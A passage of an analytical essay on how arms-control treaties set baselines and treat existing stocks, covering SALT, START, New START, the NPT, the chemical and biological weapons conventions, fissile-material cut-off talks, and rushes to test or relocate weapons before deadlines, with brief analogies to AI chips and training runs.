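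In discussions about limiting MIRVs, the Americans wanted to ban tests, which they could observe, while the Soviet side wanted to ban production, which nobody could check from outside. The two sides also disagreed because Soviet MIRVs lagged far behind, and Moscow had "no interest in being frozen in a position of inferiority", according to a briefing for Nixon (the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*). In 1964, Moscow had rejected an American proposal to freeze launchers because the United States had more weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. It accepted a freeze eight years later, after building many more silos.

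Brezhnev also complained about timing. He had read in the *Washington Post* that the United States planned ten large new submarines with 24 missiles each. Kissinger assured him that the first would not be ready until 1979, two years after the freeze was due to end. Brezhnev was not very reassured. He said that once there was a pilot boat, the rest would go through the assembly line "like pancakes". A five-year freeze restricts a country that is already building submarines much more than one that is still designing its next submarine.

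### The demand for equality

Senator Henry Jackson thought Nixon had accepted too little. According to a *Baltimore Sun* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), he objected to a Soviet lead of 2,130 to 1,710 in missile launchers. The agreement's figures put the lead at 2,358 to 1,710; the lower Soviet figure apparently leaves out most of the submarines still under construction. Jackson proposed that Congress make equal numbers the goal of the next round of talks, and the administration supported him.

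When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, its resolution included the Jackson Amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not change the existing agreement, so Congress was accepting an unequal baseline for five years on condition that it did not become permanent. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) that he was "deeply concerned about the imbalance" but backed the agreement because Nixon had promised to modernise American forces.

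Kissinger still tried to extend the freeze. In July 1974 he told Gromyko that if it ran for another five years, the United States could build one of its new Trident submarines a year instead of two (a third *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian). They did not reach a deal. In November, Brezhnev and the new president, Gerald Ford, agreed at Vladivostok on equal totals instead. Each side could have a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including up to 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs.

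Including bombers made equality easier to reach. On the 1972 figures, the Soviet Union led by about 650 missile launchers. With bombers included, its lead was about 390, with a total of roughly 2,550 to the United States' 2,160. A ceiling of 2,400 falls between those totals. Moscow also stopped insisting that the total include American aircraft based near its borders.

The two countries wrote these totals into the SALT II treaty of 1979, with a later cut to 2,250. They also exchanged official figures for their forces, which they had not done in 1972. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States 2,283, so the cut to 2,250 would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 and the United States 33. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

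The SALT I freeze was due to lapse in October 1977, but each government announced that it would keep observing the freeze while they negotiated. Both later said they would respect SALT II as well, but in May 1986 President Ronald Reagan declared that the United States would no longer base its forces on "standards contained in the SALT structure" (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The side with less therefore has a reason to be careful about accepting an interim baseline, which can last a long time if nobody agrees on its successor.

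### What an equal ceiling demands

An equal ceiling requires the side that holds more to cut more, and may allow the other side to build. The START I treaty of 1991 set the ceiling low enough that both sides had to cut. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. According to inventories attached to the treaty, the Soviet Union had 2,500 missiles and bombers in September 1990 and the United States had 2,246. Over seven years, the Soviet Union had to give up 900 and the United States 646.

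The United States held more strategic nuclear arms than Russia when New START took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the holdings the two governments declared for that day. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) lists the treaty's limits.

| | Limit for each side | United States, 2011 | Russia, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
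| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

The United States had to reduce in all three categories, and Russia only in the last. Russia could have deployed 179 more missiles and bombers but added few, and had 527 deployed when the limits became binding in February 2018. So a party below the ceiling does not necessarily build up to it, though Russia was also replacing old missiles at the time and may not have been able to afford many more.

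The side with more weapons had reasons to agree to this. Each party could choose which weapons to give up, and would naturally start with the old ones. It also had years to make the cuts, and it gained a limit on what the other could build later. New START was also easier on the larger force because it limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. The United States could meet the limit partly by taking warheads off missiles and storing them.

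### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian long-range nuclear forces without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. The previous September, President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the treaty's main limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Those limits had become an unofficial baseline that either government could abandon without notice.

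Stored warheads now matter more. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said in February that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" it could use. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began a race to load extra warheads, Russia might load them faster.

DiNanno also said a new agreement should go beyond the old one by covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and by addressing China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not join negotiations at this stage, and that the United States and Russia had a "special and primary responsibility" to cut first. China has far fewer warheads than either country, so a freeze would keep it in third place,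 while an equal ceiling near the New START level would let it add hundreds.

Even the informal limits are hard to check. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the two sides stopped exchanging full inventories. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Axios reported in February 2026 that negotiators had discussed observing the limits for another six months, but did not say whether this would include verification.

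## What happens to old stocks when a treaty bans something?

Treaties that ban a weapon have treated existing weapons in different ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred every other party from getting any. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons required every owner to destroy its stock. Governments have discussed a treaty to stop production of uranium and plutonium for bombs for more than thirty years without agreeing on one, largely because they disagree about whether it should cover existing stocks.

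### Five countries and a date

Article IX(3) of UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five countries met this definition: the United States (which first exploded a device in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Any other country that joins must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of its civilian nuclear sites.

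The cut-off date had already passed when most governments saw the draft. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted it to the disarmament talks in Geneva on 24 August 1967, according to a diplomatic cable in the National Security Archive's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. No country carried out a first test between China's in October 1964 and India's in May 1974, so any date in those years would have produced the same list of five. But if the drafters had chosen the day the treaty took effect, 5 March 1970, a country close to having a bomb would have had two and a half years after the draft was submitted to test one and join the list.

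The drafters also chose a test that was easy to apply. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, so nobody needed inspections to tell which states qualified. A bomb that its owner had never exploded did not count. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991 as a non-nuclear state.

The date determined which states could have nuclear weapons, but the treaty set no baseline for how many. The Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 10,000 warheads in 1968 to roughly 40,000 in the mid-1980s without breaching any numerical limit in the treaty.

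In return, Article VI commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and achieve nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or penalty. Podvig (2024), in *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*, calls this obligation "arguably unenforceable" and notes that the treaty gives the other parties few ways to influence disarmament.

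The non-nuclear states had some leverage at first, because the treaty was to run for only 25 years unless the parties extended it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely and adopted a programme that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and a ban on producing material for weapons, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, recorded. By agreeing to the extension, the non-nuclear states gave up their main bargaining tool before they had received what they bargained for. Governments finished the text of the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and they have not negotiated the production ban.

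India had objected to the terms from the start. In 1965 the UN General Assembly called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. India's negotiators argued that the treaty failed this standard because it let the five build more bombs without limit while barring other countries from building any. India abstained when the Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. France also abstained, according to the roll call published by the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites).

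Staying out of the treaty affected France and India very differently. France could join as a nuclear-weapon state at any time, and did so in 1992, as did China. India tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. In 1998, after five more Indian tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*.

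Whether the 1967 date made the five arsenals legitimate or only recorded that they existed is debatable, but the text supports the second reading. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state applies "for the purposes of this Treaty", it comes in a paragraph about how the treaty takes effect, and no article gives anyone a right to nuclear weapons. The definition also covered France and China when neither wanted to join, so it looks more like a description than a reward.

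But the treaty attached permanent consequences to that description. A party on the list can keep its weapons indefinitely while it negotiates, or says it is willing to, while a country with identical weapons but a later test cannot join. Although the description is legally a record, I would call it close to an entitlement in practice.

The promise to disarm has not removed the nuclear arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that military stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 in a year to 9,745. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament in November 2026, six months after the latest conference to review the treaty.

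### Destroying everything

Article II of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention required every party to destroy its biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the convention taking effect on 26 March 1975. Parties did not have to declare what they had, and the convention provided for no inspections. They agreed to exchange information about past weapons programmes only in 1991, as a political commitment rather than a treaty duty.

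The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stock before the Biological Weapons Convention's period for destruction began. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Because the convention set a deadline for destroying stocks but did not require states to declare them, other governments had no declared figure to compare with what they later learned.

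The Biological Weapons Convention allows parties to keep agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", such as developing vaccines, in quantities that those purposes justify, but it sets no numerical limit. In 1975 American senators learned that the CIA had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered its destruction. Even that small amount was enough for thousands of lethal doses, so a limit by weight would have been little use.

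The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, is far more detailed. Under Article III, each party has thirty days after joining to declare the location and quantity of its chemical weapons. It must also declare any plant that has produced them since 1 January 1946, even if the plant has closed. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declaration and watch the weapons being destroyed.

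The original parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had ten years to destroy their stockpiles. They had to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous category within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest by 29 April 2007. Members could extend that deadline by up to five years.

If owners destroy their stocks by equal percentages, the larger owner stays ahead until the stocks are gone. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000, so after each had destroyed 45 per cent, Russia would have had 22,000 tonnes left and the United States 15,400. Neither had much reason to contest the other's starting figure, because both were going to zero. An owner that wants to cheat on a destruction treaty will declare too little, so inspectors need to look for undeclared stocks. Under the missile freeze of 1972, by contrast,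 the Soviet Union gained by claiming more submarines than it probably had, so inspectors of a similar freeze would also need to check that the declared items exist.

Destroying the declared chemical weapons took 26 years. Albania finished first, in 2007, followed by South Korea in 2008 and India in 2009. Russia started late because it lacked money, and finished in 2017. In the United States, people living near the storage sites objected to incinerators, so the army had to develop other methods for its last two depots. It destroyed its final rocket in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. The OPCW then announced that all 72,304 tonnes declared by eight countries had been destroyed. Its members had decided in 2011 to let the late countries continue under closer reporting, which was sensible because punishing them would not have destroyed the weapons any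 faster.

"Declared" is an important qualification. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but inspectors never accepted that its declaration was complete.

The convention has separate rules for weapons that nobody was keeping on purpose. Farmers in Belgium and France still plough up gas shells from the First World War, and it would make little sense to treat either country as having a chemical arsenal because of them. The convention therefore defines "old chemical weapons" as those made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and too decayed to use. A country must declare the ones it finds, but can dispose of those from before 1925 as toxic waste. It does not have to declare weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and has left there, or dumped at sea before 1985.

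Abandoned weapons are weapons that one country left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the second country's consent. The country that left them must pay for their destruction and provide the experts and equipment. Japan accepted this duty for the shells its army left in China in 1945, perhaps several hundred thousand of them, and was still digging up and destroying them long after the 2012 deadline. Responsibility for a stock can therefore depend on who made it as well as where it is now.

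For protective research, such as testing gas masks and antidotes, each party may have up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals at any time. The limit is the same for every country, whatever it owned before 1997.

### Stopping production only

Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. The two most important kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium that has been separated from used reactor fuel. No country can build a nuclear weapon without one of them, so a ban on making more would limit the growth of every arsenal.

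In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus. Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, spent over a year looking for a mandate that every member could accept. Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt wanted it to mention existing stocks, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). The five nuclear-weapon states and India replied that the Assembly's resolution covered only future production.

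Shannon left stocks out of the mandate and put the disagreement in his covering report, *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (1995). He explained there that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" past production once talks begin. This was enough for consensus on the mandate, but it did not settle whether the treaty would cover existing stocks, and a country that expected to lose that argument could still prevent the talks from starting.

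Negotiations have hardly started. The Conference on Disarmament set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and the committee met for about three weeks. In 2009 the members agreed to try again, but Pakistan blocked the work.

### What a production ban would preserve

Kristensen and Korda give the following estimates for the beginning of 2025. "Other plutonium" is separated plutonium that its owner made for civilian use or has promised not to use in weapons.

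| Tonnes | Uranium for weapons | Plutonium for weapons | Other plutonium | Military production ended (uranium / plutonium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | 106 | 1988 / 2010 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 1992 / 1988 |
| France | 25 | 6 | 99 | 1996 / 1992 |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | 117 | 1962 / 1995 |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | 0.04 | 1987 / 1991 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 | 0.62 | none | continues |
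| India | none | 0.73 | 11 | continues |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 | none | unknown / continues |
| North Korea | uncertain | 0.04 | none | uncertain / continues |

India also has about six tonnes of enriched uranium for submarine reactors, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44 tonnes of civilian plutonium. Russia and the United States together have 94 per cent of the uranium available for weapons and 90 per cent of the plutonium. A production ban would preserve these shares for a very long time, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years and uranium-235 a far longer one. A gap in AI chips, by contrast, might close as the chips wear out.

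The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have all stopped producing fissile material for weapons, so a ban on production would restrict most of them little, though China may be the exception. Russia has about 20 kilograms of weapons plutonium for each of its roughly 4,400 warheads. China has about 4.7 kilograms for each of its 620, and Kristensen and Korda expect its arsenal to keep growing. If a modern warhead needs around four kilograms, as analysts commonly assume, China could not add many without making more plutonium. China has been building civilian plants that could separate plutonium, and it stopped reporting its civilian stock after 2016.

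### Pakistan's case

Pakistan says a ban on production alone "will freeze existing unequal and large nuclear arsenals" (quoted in Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2023*, 2023). Its main concern is India. In the columns for weapons material, Pakistan looks better supplied than India, with 5.5 tonnes of enriched uranium to India's none. Pakistani experts point instead to India's 11 tonnes of other plutonium, which those columns leave out.

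The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. This is a generous allowance for an experienced builder, but it lets us compare the two materials. Pakistan has enough for about 275 bombs and India for about 90. If India's other plutonium counts too, its total rises to more than 1,400. (The estimate of 11 tonnes could be wrong by six either way. With only five tonnes, India would still have enough for about 700.)

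The dispute is therefore over what to count, as it was with the half-built American battleships in 1921. India's plutonium comes from power-reactor fuel and is meant for a new type of reactor. Weapon designers prefer a purer grade, and Podvig thinks India is unlikely to use this material directly in weapons, but Kristensen and Korda note that it would work even in a first-generation design. International inspectors do not monitor most of it. When India and the United States agreed in 2005 to cooperate on civilian nuclear power, India decided to keep its plutonium separation plants closed to the IAEA.

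There is also a more general argument for including stocks. If a treaty bans only production, a government could still enlarge its arsenal by moving existing material from civilian stores or submarine fuel into weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations* (2015), some officials concluded that even a promise not to increase weapons stocks would need a baseline. Others wanted the treaty to reduce stocks as well, because otherwise some countries would have too little reason to join. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has called for the elimination of all existing stocks.

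### The case for leaving stocks out

The nuclear-weapon states first relied on the wording of the mandate, but they have better arguments for excluding existing stocks. The United Nations experts who opposed including stocks said that some countries could not accurately reconstruct decades of production, and that honest errors might lead to accusations of cheating. Much of the material is also inside weapons, or in parts whose shape is secret, so inspectors could not measure it freely.

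The estimate of Russia's uranium, 672 tonnes, could be wrong by 120 tonnes in either direction, which shows how serious the accounting problem is. That margin is larger than the combined weapons uranium of every country except Russia and the United States, and enough for more than 4,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. But the difficulty of checking a declaration is not a strong reason to have none. The United States and Britain have both published accounts of their military stocks, and even an imperfect figure can serve as a reference for later cuts.

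The opponents also argued that too few countries might join a treaty covering stocks, while one covering only production would at least stop arsenals from growing, and governments could negotiate reductions separately. History gives this argument some support. UNIDIR's *Fissile materials scope stocks and verification* (1999) estimated the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at 1,700 tonnes. By 2025 it was about 1,240 tonnes. Much of the fall came from a bilateral deal under which Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into power-station fuel.

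Separate reductions have gone much worse for plutonium than for uranium. In 2010 the United States and Russia each confirmed a commitment to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) reports that Russia formally left that agreement in October 2025. The United States had ended its disposal programme in May that year and offered the plutonium to industry. France has said it will use material from weapons it dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary. Diluted uranium is hard to turn back into bomb material, but a government can withdraw its promise to dispose of plutonium that is still in storage.

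### Formulas for a compromise

Several proposals would cover part of the stock. Meerburg (2009) described a compromise in which countries would promise not to make weapons from existing civilian material, military surplus or submarine fuel, but could keep what was already set aside for weapons. This would directly address Pakistan's complaint about Indian plutonium, but India would give up the most and would presumably want something in return. Podvig suggests a narrower arrangement, in which India would show that it was not using this plutonium in weapons but could still burn it in reactors.

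The United Nations experts considered letting each country declare its own surplus, which it could then never take back for weapons. But each government would decide how much it needed, so one that feared losing the material could declare no surplus. Some experts also disliked the word "excess" because it implies that the rest is legitimate, which is the same worry critics have about the 1967 date.

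A treaty could also require countries to declare their stocks without requiring cuts. Podvig favours this, and would add procedures for destroying material under international control, which countries could use whenever a separate agreement released material from weapons. He doubts that any treaty could dictate how much each country must give up, since countries would have to agree on how many warheads each of them needs.

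A second UN expert group proposed postponing the argument over existing stocks. Governments could bring a general treaty into force first and negotiate protocols later, possibly on a fixed timetable. According to Arms Control Today's *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty*, the group's chair, Heidi Hulan, repeated a description of its 2018 report as "two inches from a negotiating text". Meyer (2018), in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, instead saw a set of options much like the one from 2015, and called the hope of an early start to negotiations in Geneva "wishful thinking".

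Meyer has been right so far. The Conference still had no treaty when Pakistan took over its presidency on 17 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). This was the last presidency of the year's session, and its main tasks were the annual report and a UN resolution on it, according to Dawn's *Pakistan Assumes Presidency of UN Disarmament Conference* (2026). Meyer suggested moving the talks to a forum where no single country has a veto. That would probably produce a text, but if Pakistan and India stayed out, it would mainly bind countries that have already stopped.

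### Why governments agreed, or didn't

The NPT could take effect without the countries that objected most, because it needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty others. India's refusal to join could not stop it. Most of the forty had no realistic plan to build a bomb, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either, along with a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. The unequal terms were hardest to accept for a country that could build a bomb and had a nuclear-armed rival next door, which was India's position after China's test.

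Governments gave up chemical weapons after the largest owners had decided they could do without them. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. President George H. W. Bush still wanted to keep 2 per cent of the American stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the convention. Other governments objected that this would create two classes of member, as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, and the negotiators finished the text the following year. Countries without the weapons had more influence than in 1968 because the United States wanted them inside the treaty and no longer had much need for the weapons itself.

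Limits on production alone have worked between countries that already had more than enough of the material. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed to close their remaining reactors for weapons plutonium, and Russia accepted that it could not use in weapons anything those reactors had made since 1 January 1995, more than two years before signature. Russia kept the last reactor running until 2010, partly because a nearby town depended on it for heat, and by then it had about 15 tonnes of plutonium that it could not use in weapons. Russia could accept this because it had another 88 tonnes, whereas Pakistan has 0.62 tonnes.

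## Do parties build more before the cut-off date?

Parties often hurry before a limit takes effect. In the best-documented cases, they rushed to finish something an agreement was about to stop, or to move weapons where it would not apply. Clear cases of parties building more to raise their baseline are rarer, partly because negotiators have often chosen baseline dates that had already passed.

The incentive to build early is easy to work out. Suppose a unit of some kind, such as a missile or a data centre, costs 8 to build and is worth 6 to its owner. Nobody builds it. Now suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a treaty that will count the unit toward its owner's baseline, and that the right to hold one more unit is worth 5. The unit is then worth

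6 + 0.6 × 5 = 9

and the owner builds it. With these numbers, any chance of a treaty above 40 per cent is enough, so good news from the negotiations can cause building that nobody would otherwise have done.

An earlier cut-off date can reverse this. If the owner must scrap anything built after a date that has already passed, the unit is useful only if the treaty fails, so it is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Under a milder rule, the owner could keep the unit but would get no credit for it. The unit would then be worth 6, which is still too little to justify building it.

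The scrapping rule also deters people with innocent reasons to build. If a unit is worth 10 to an owner who would have built it without any prospect of a treaty, the rule cuts its value to 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the owner doesn't build it. If the talks then fail, everyone has gone without something useful for no benefit.

### A model of arming before talks

Only one party makes a choice in that example. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two parties who each decide whether to arm, knowing they may negotiate later. It finds that peace talks can lead to more arming and more war.

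Two players dispute a prize worth 1. Each secretly decides whether to arm, which reduces its payoff by *k*. Each then demands a share of the prize. The players settle if their demands add up to 1 or less, and fight otherwise. War destroys part of the prize and leaves *v*. Players of equal strength each win half the time, while an armed player beats an unarmed one with probability *p*.

Take *v* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.09, which are illustrative values. An armed player can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting an unarmed one, so the unarmed player concedes 0.64 and keeps 0.36. Two unarmed players take 0.5 each. Two armed players fight, and each expects 0.4. If the other side arms with probability *q*, a player's two choices pay

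arming: 0.4*q* + 0.64(1 − *q*) − 0.09

not arming: 0.36*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)

These are equal when *q* = 0.5, so each player arms half the time. They fight when both have armed, which happens a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the players tell each other how strong they are before they make their demands. If this lets two armed players agree to split the prize instead of fighting in one case out of ten, arming becomes slightly less dangerous and *q* rises to about 0.56. War then breaks out in 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.9, or 28 per cent, of disputes, up from 25 per cent.

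This happens because the only deterrent to arming is the risk of fighting another armed player, so players keep arming until that risk is high enough to stop them. If talks make each meeting between armed players less likely to end in a fight, more players arm until the overall risk to an armed player returns to its earlier level. There are then more armed players, each facing the same risk as before, so there are more wars.

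Meirowitz and colleagues prove this for a middle range of arming costs, when war is not too destructive and an armed player has a large advantage. They also find that a mediator can avoid the problem by hearing each side's report in private and sometimes keeping an armed player from learning that the other side is unarmed. The armed player then accepts less, so each side has less to gain from arming.

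The model has no treaty limits, baselines or inspectors, and its players can't see each other's weapons, whereas satellites can photograph a missile silo or a data centre. It still gives a reason to expect that more people will arm if those who have armed are treated more gently. A baseline that gives full credit for recent building treats them more gently in this way. We have to look at the historical record to see whether governments respond to it in practice.

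### Nuclear tests before a deadline

*United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) lists 32 US nuclear tests in 1957, 77 in 1958 and none in 1959. A moratorium began on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union also roughly doubled its tests, from 16 in 1957 to 34 in 1958.

The American nuclear weapons laboratories expected a moratorium on testing. In late 1957 they and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked for an unprecedented number of tests for the next year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Hardtack II*). President Eisenhower resisted part of the request because he didn't want to endanger the disarmament talks. On 22 August 1958, four days after a series of 35 tests in the Pacific ended, he announced that the United States would suspend testing (Meade, in *Hardtack I*). He then approved a second series, in Nevada. The laboratories fired 37 devices there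 between 12 September and 30 October, and another was hanging from a balloon, ready to fire, when the deadline passed.

Eighteen of the 37 were safety tests, in which the laboratories checked that an accident wouldn't set off a full nuclear explosion. These are hard to see as a grab for military advantage, though they too would have been impossible after the deadline. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the 1958 burst of testing partly to the approaching moratorium and partly to the general momentum of the arms race. That momentum could explain a busy year, but not 37 tests in seven weeks.

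A similar surge came before the treaty of August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States carried out 98 tests in 1962, its highest total for any year, and Norris and Cochran attribute this to the expected ban. But the Soviet Union had broken the testing moratorium in September 1961 with a series of 50 explosions, and the American laboratories had nearly three years of postponed tests to catch up on. Either would have led to many tests in 1962 even if no ban had been expected.

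The clearest case is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It capped each underground nuclear weapons test at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but only from 31 March 1976. In the talks before the signing, Kissinger told Gromyko that until the cap took effect "there are no restrictions at all", according to the Office of the Historian's record. Norris and Cochran estimate the yields of American tests as follows.

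| Year | US tests | Total yield (kilotons) | Average per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 26 | 352 | 14 |
| 1973 | 24 | 1,082 | 45 |
| 1974 | 23 | 804 | 35 |
| 1975 | 22 | 4,048 | 184 |
| 1976 | 21 | 4,514 | 215 |
| 1977 | 20 | 472 | 24 |

The number of tests hardly changed, but their average size rose about fivefold in 1975 and fell by nearly 90% after 1976. The government held a series of high-yield tests in March 1976, the last month it could do so. The totals are rough because officials usually published only a range for each test, so Norris and Cochran had to assume a typical value. No plausible error would be large enough to account for the jump.

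The Soviet Union also rushed to test before the cut-off date. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976 and at least 13 American ones, although the American count includes a very large test from 1971. His Soviet counterpart, Roland Timerbaev, says in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s and had much less need for very large tests.

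If so, the limit required little sacrifice, which helps explain why the two sides agreed on the text in a few weeks, but not why American yields then went up. According to Timerbaev's diary, a former Kissinger aide said the American military had wanted a threshold of 600 kilotons. The military presumably still wanted to do large tests, and the 21-month delay gave it time to do them.

France stopped nuclear testing in 1992, but resumed it when a complete ban was approaching. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight last tests, after which France would sign the ban. It carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996 and then closed its test site in the Pacific. French officials said they needed to confirm the design of a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations. The coming ban explains why France tested when it did, despite protests around the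 world.

China kept testing nuclear weapons until eight weeks before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. It tested twice a year in 1994, 1995 and 1996, with the last test on 29 July 1996. It had tested once or twice in most years since 1990, so the deadline apparently affected when China stopped testing more than how often it tested.

None of these tests raised any country's baseline, because no treaty gave credit for past explosions, but the testers kept the knowledge they gained. A limit on an activity can therefore cause a rush even if the parties give no credit for earlier work. The same would apply to a limit on AI training runs, since a developer keeps the model after the run has finished.

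### Tanks beyond the Urals

Parties that expect a treaty to make them destroy weapons have the opposite incentive, which is to be seen holding fewer. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 countries signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Members had to destroy or convert any of these weapons they held in that area above their limits, but weapons east of the Urals didn't count.

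The Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the area when the talks began in 1989, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Its share of the eventual limit was 13,150, so it would have had to get rid of 28,430. On the day before signature it declared only 20,694 tanks, which left 7,544 to get rid of. It had moved more than 57,000 weapons of all types east of the Urals, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American officials had predicted that the treaty would require the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 weapons, but it required about 23,000.

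Much of the movement had other causes. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) lists three: cuts that the Soviet Union had announced on its own, agreements to withdraw its troops and their tanks from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and the military's wish to avoid destroying equipment. Soviet diplomats also pointed out that they had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989, and that their foreign minister had sent Washington a list of the transfers a month before signature.

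The military's reassignment of units is better evidence of evasion than its movement of tanks by train. It transferred three army divisions to the navy, created new "coastal defence" units with another 813 tanks, and then argued that the treaty didn't cover naval forces. Withdrawing from central Europe required none of this, and it is difficult to think of another reason for it besides evasion. The three divisions held a small part of the total equipment, with 120 tanks, 753 armoured vehicles and 234 artillery pieces, according to Federation of American Scientists figures.

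The transfers broke no rule, because the treaty did not yet exist. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*, NATO thought they were contrary to the spirit of the talks. Several governments put off ratification. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the naval units' weapons. It also pledged to eliminate about a quarter of the weapons it had moved east, or at least 14,500, including 6,000 tanks. Russia later carried out the pledge.

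The Senate committee concluded that the only practical alternative would have been to negotiate faster. Arguably, the parties could also have used the holdings the Warsaw Pact published in January 1989, instead of those at signature, to calculate how much each country had to destroy. The Soviet Union would then have gained nothing by moving tanks east. But it might have refused to sign, and the treaty was already very favourable to the West.

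### The SS-23 missiles

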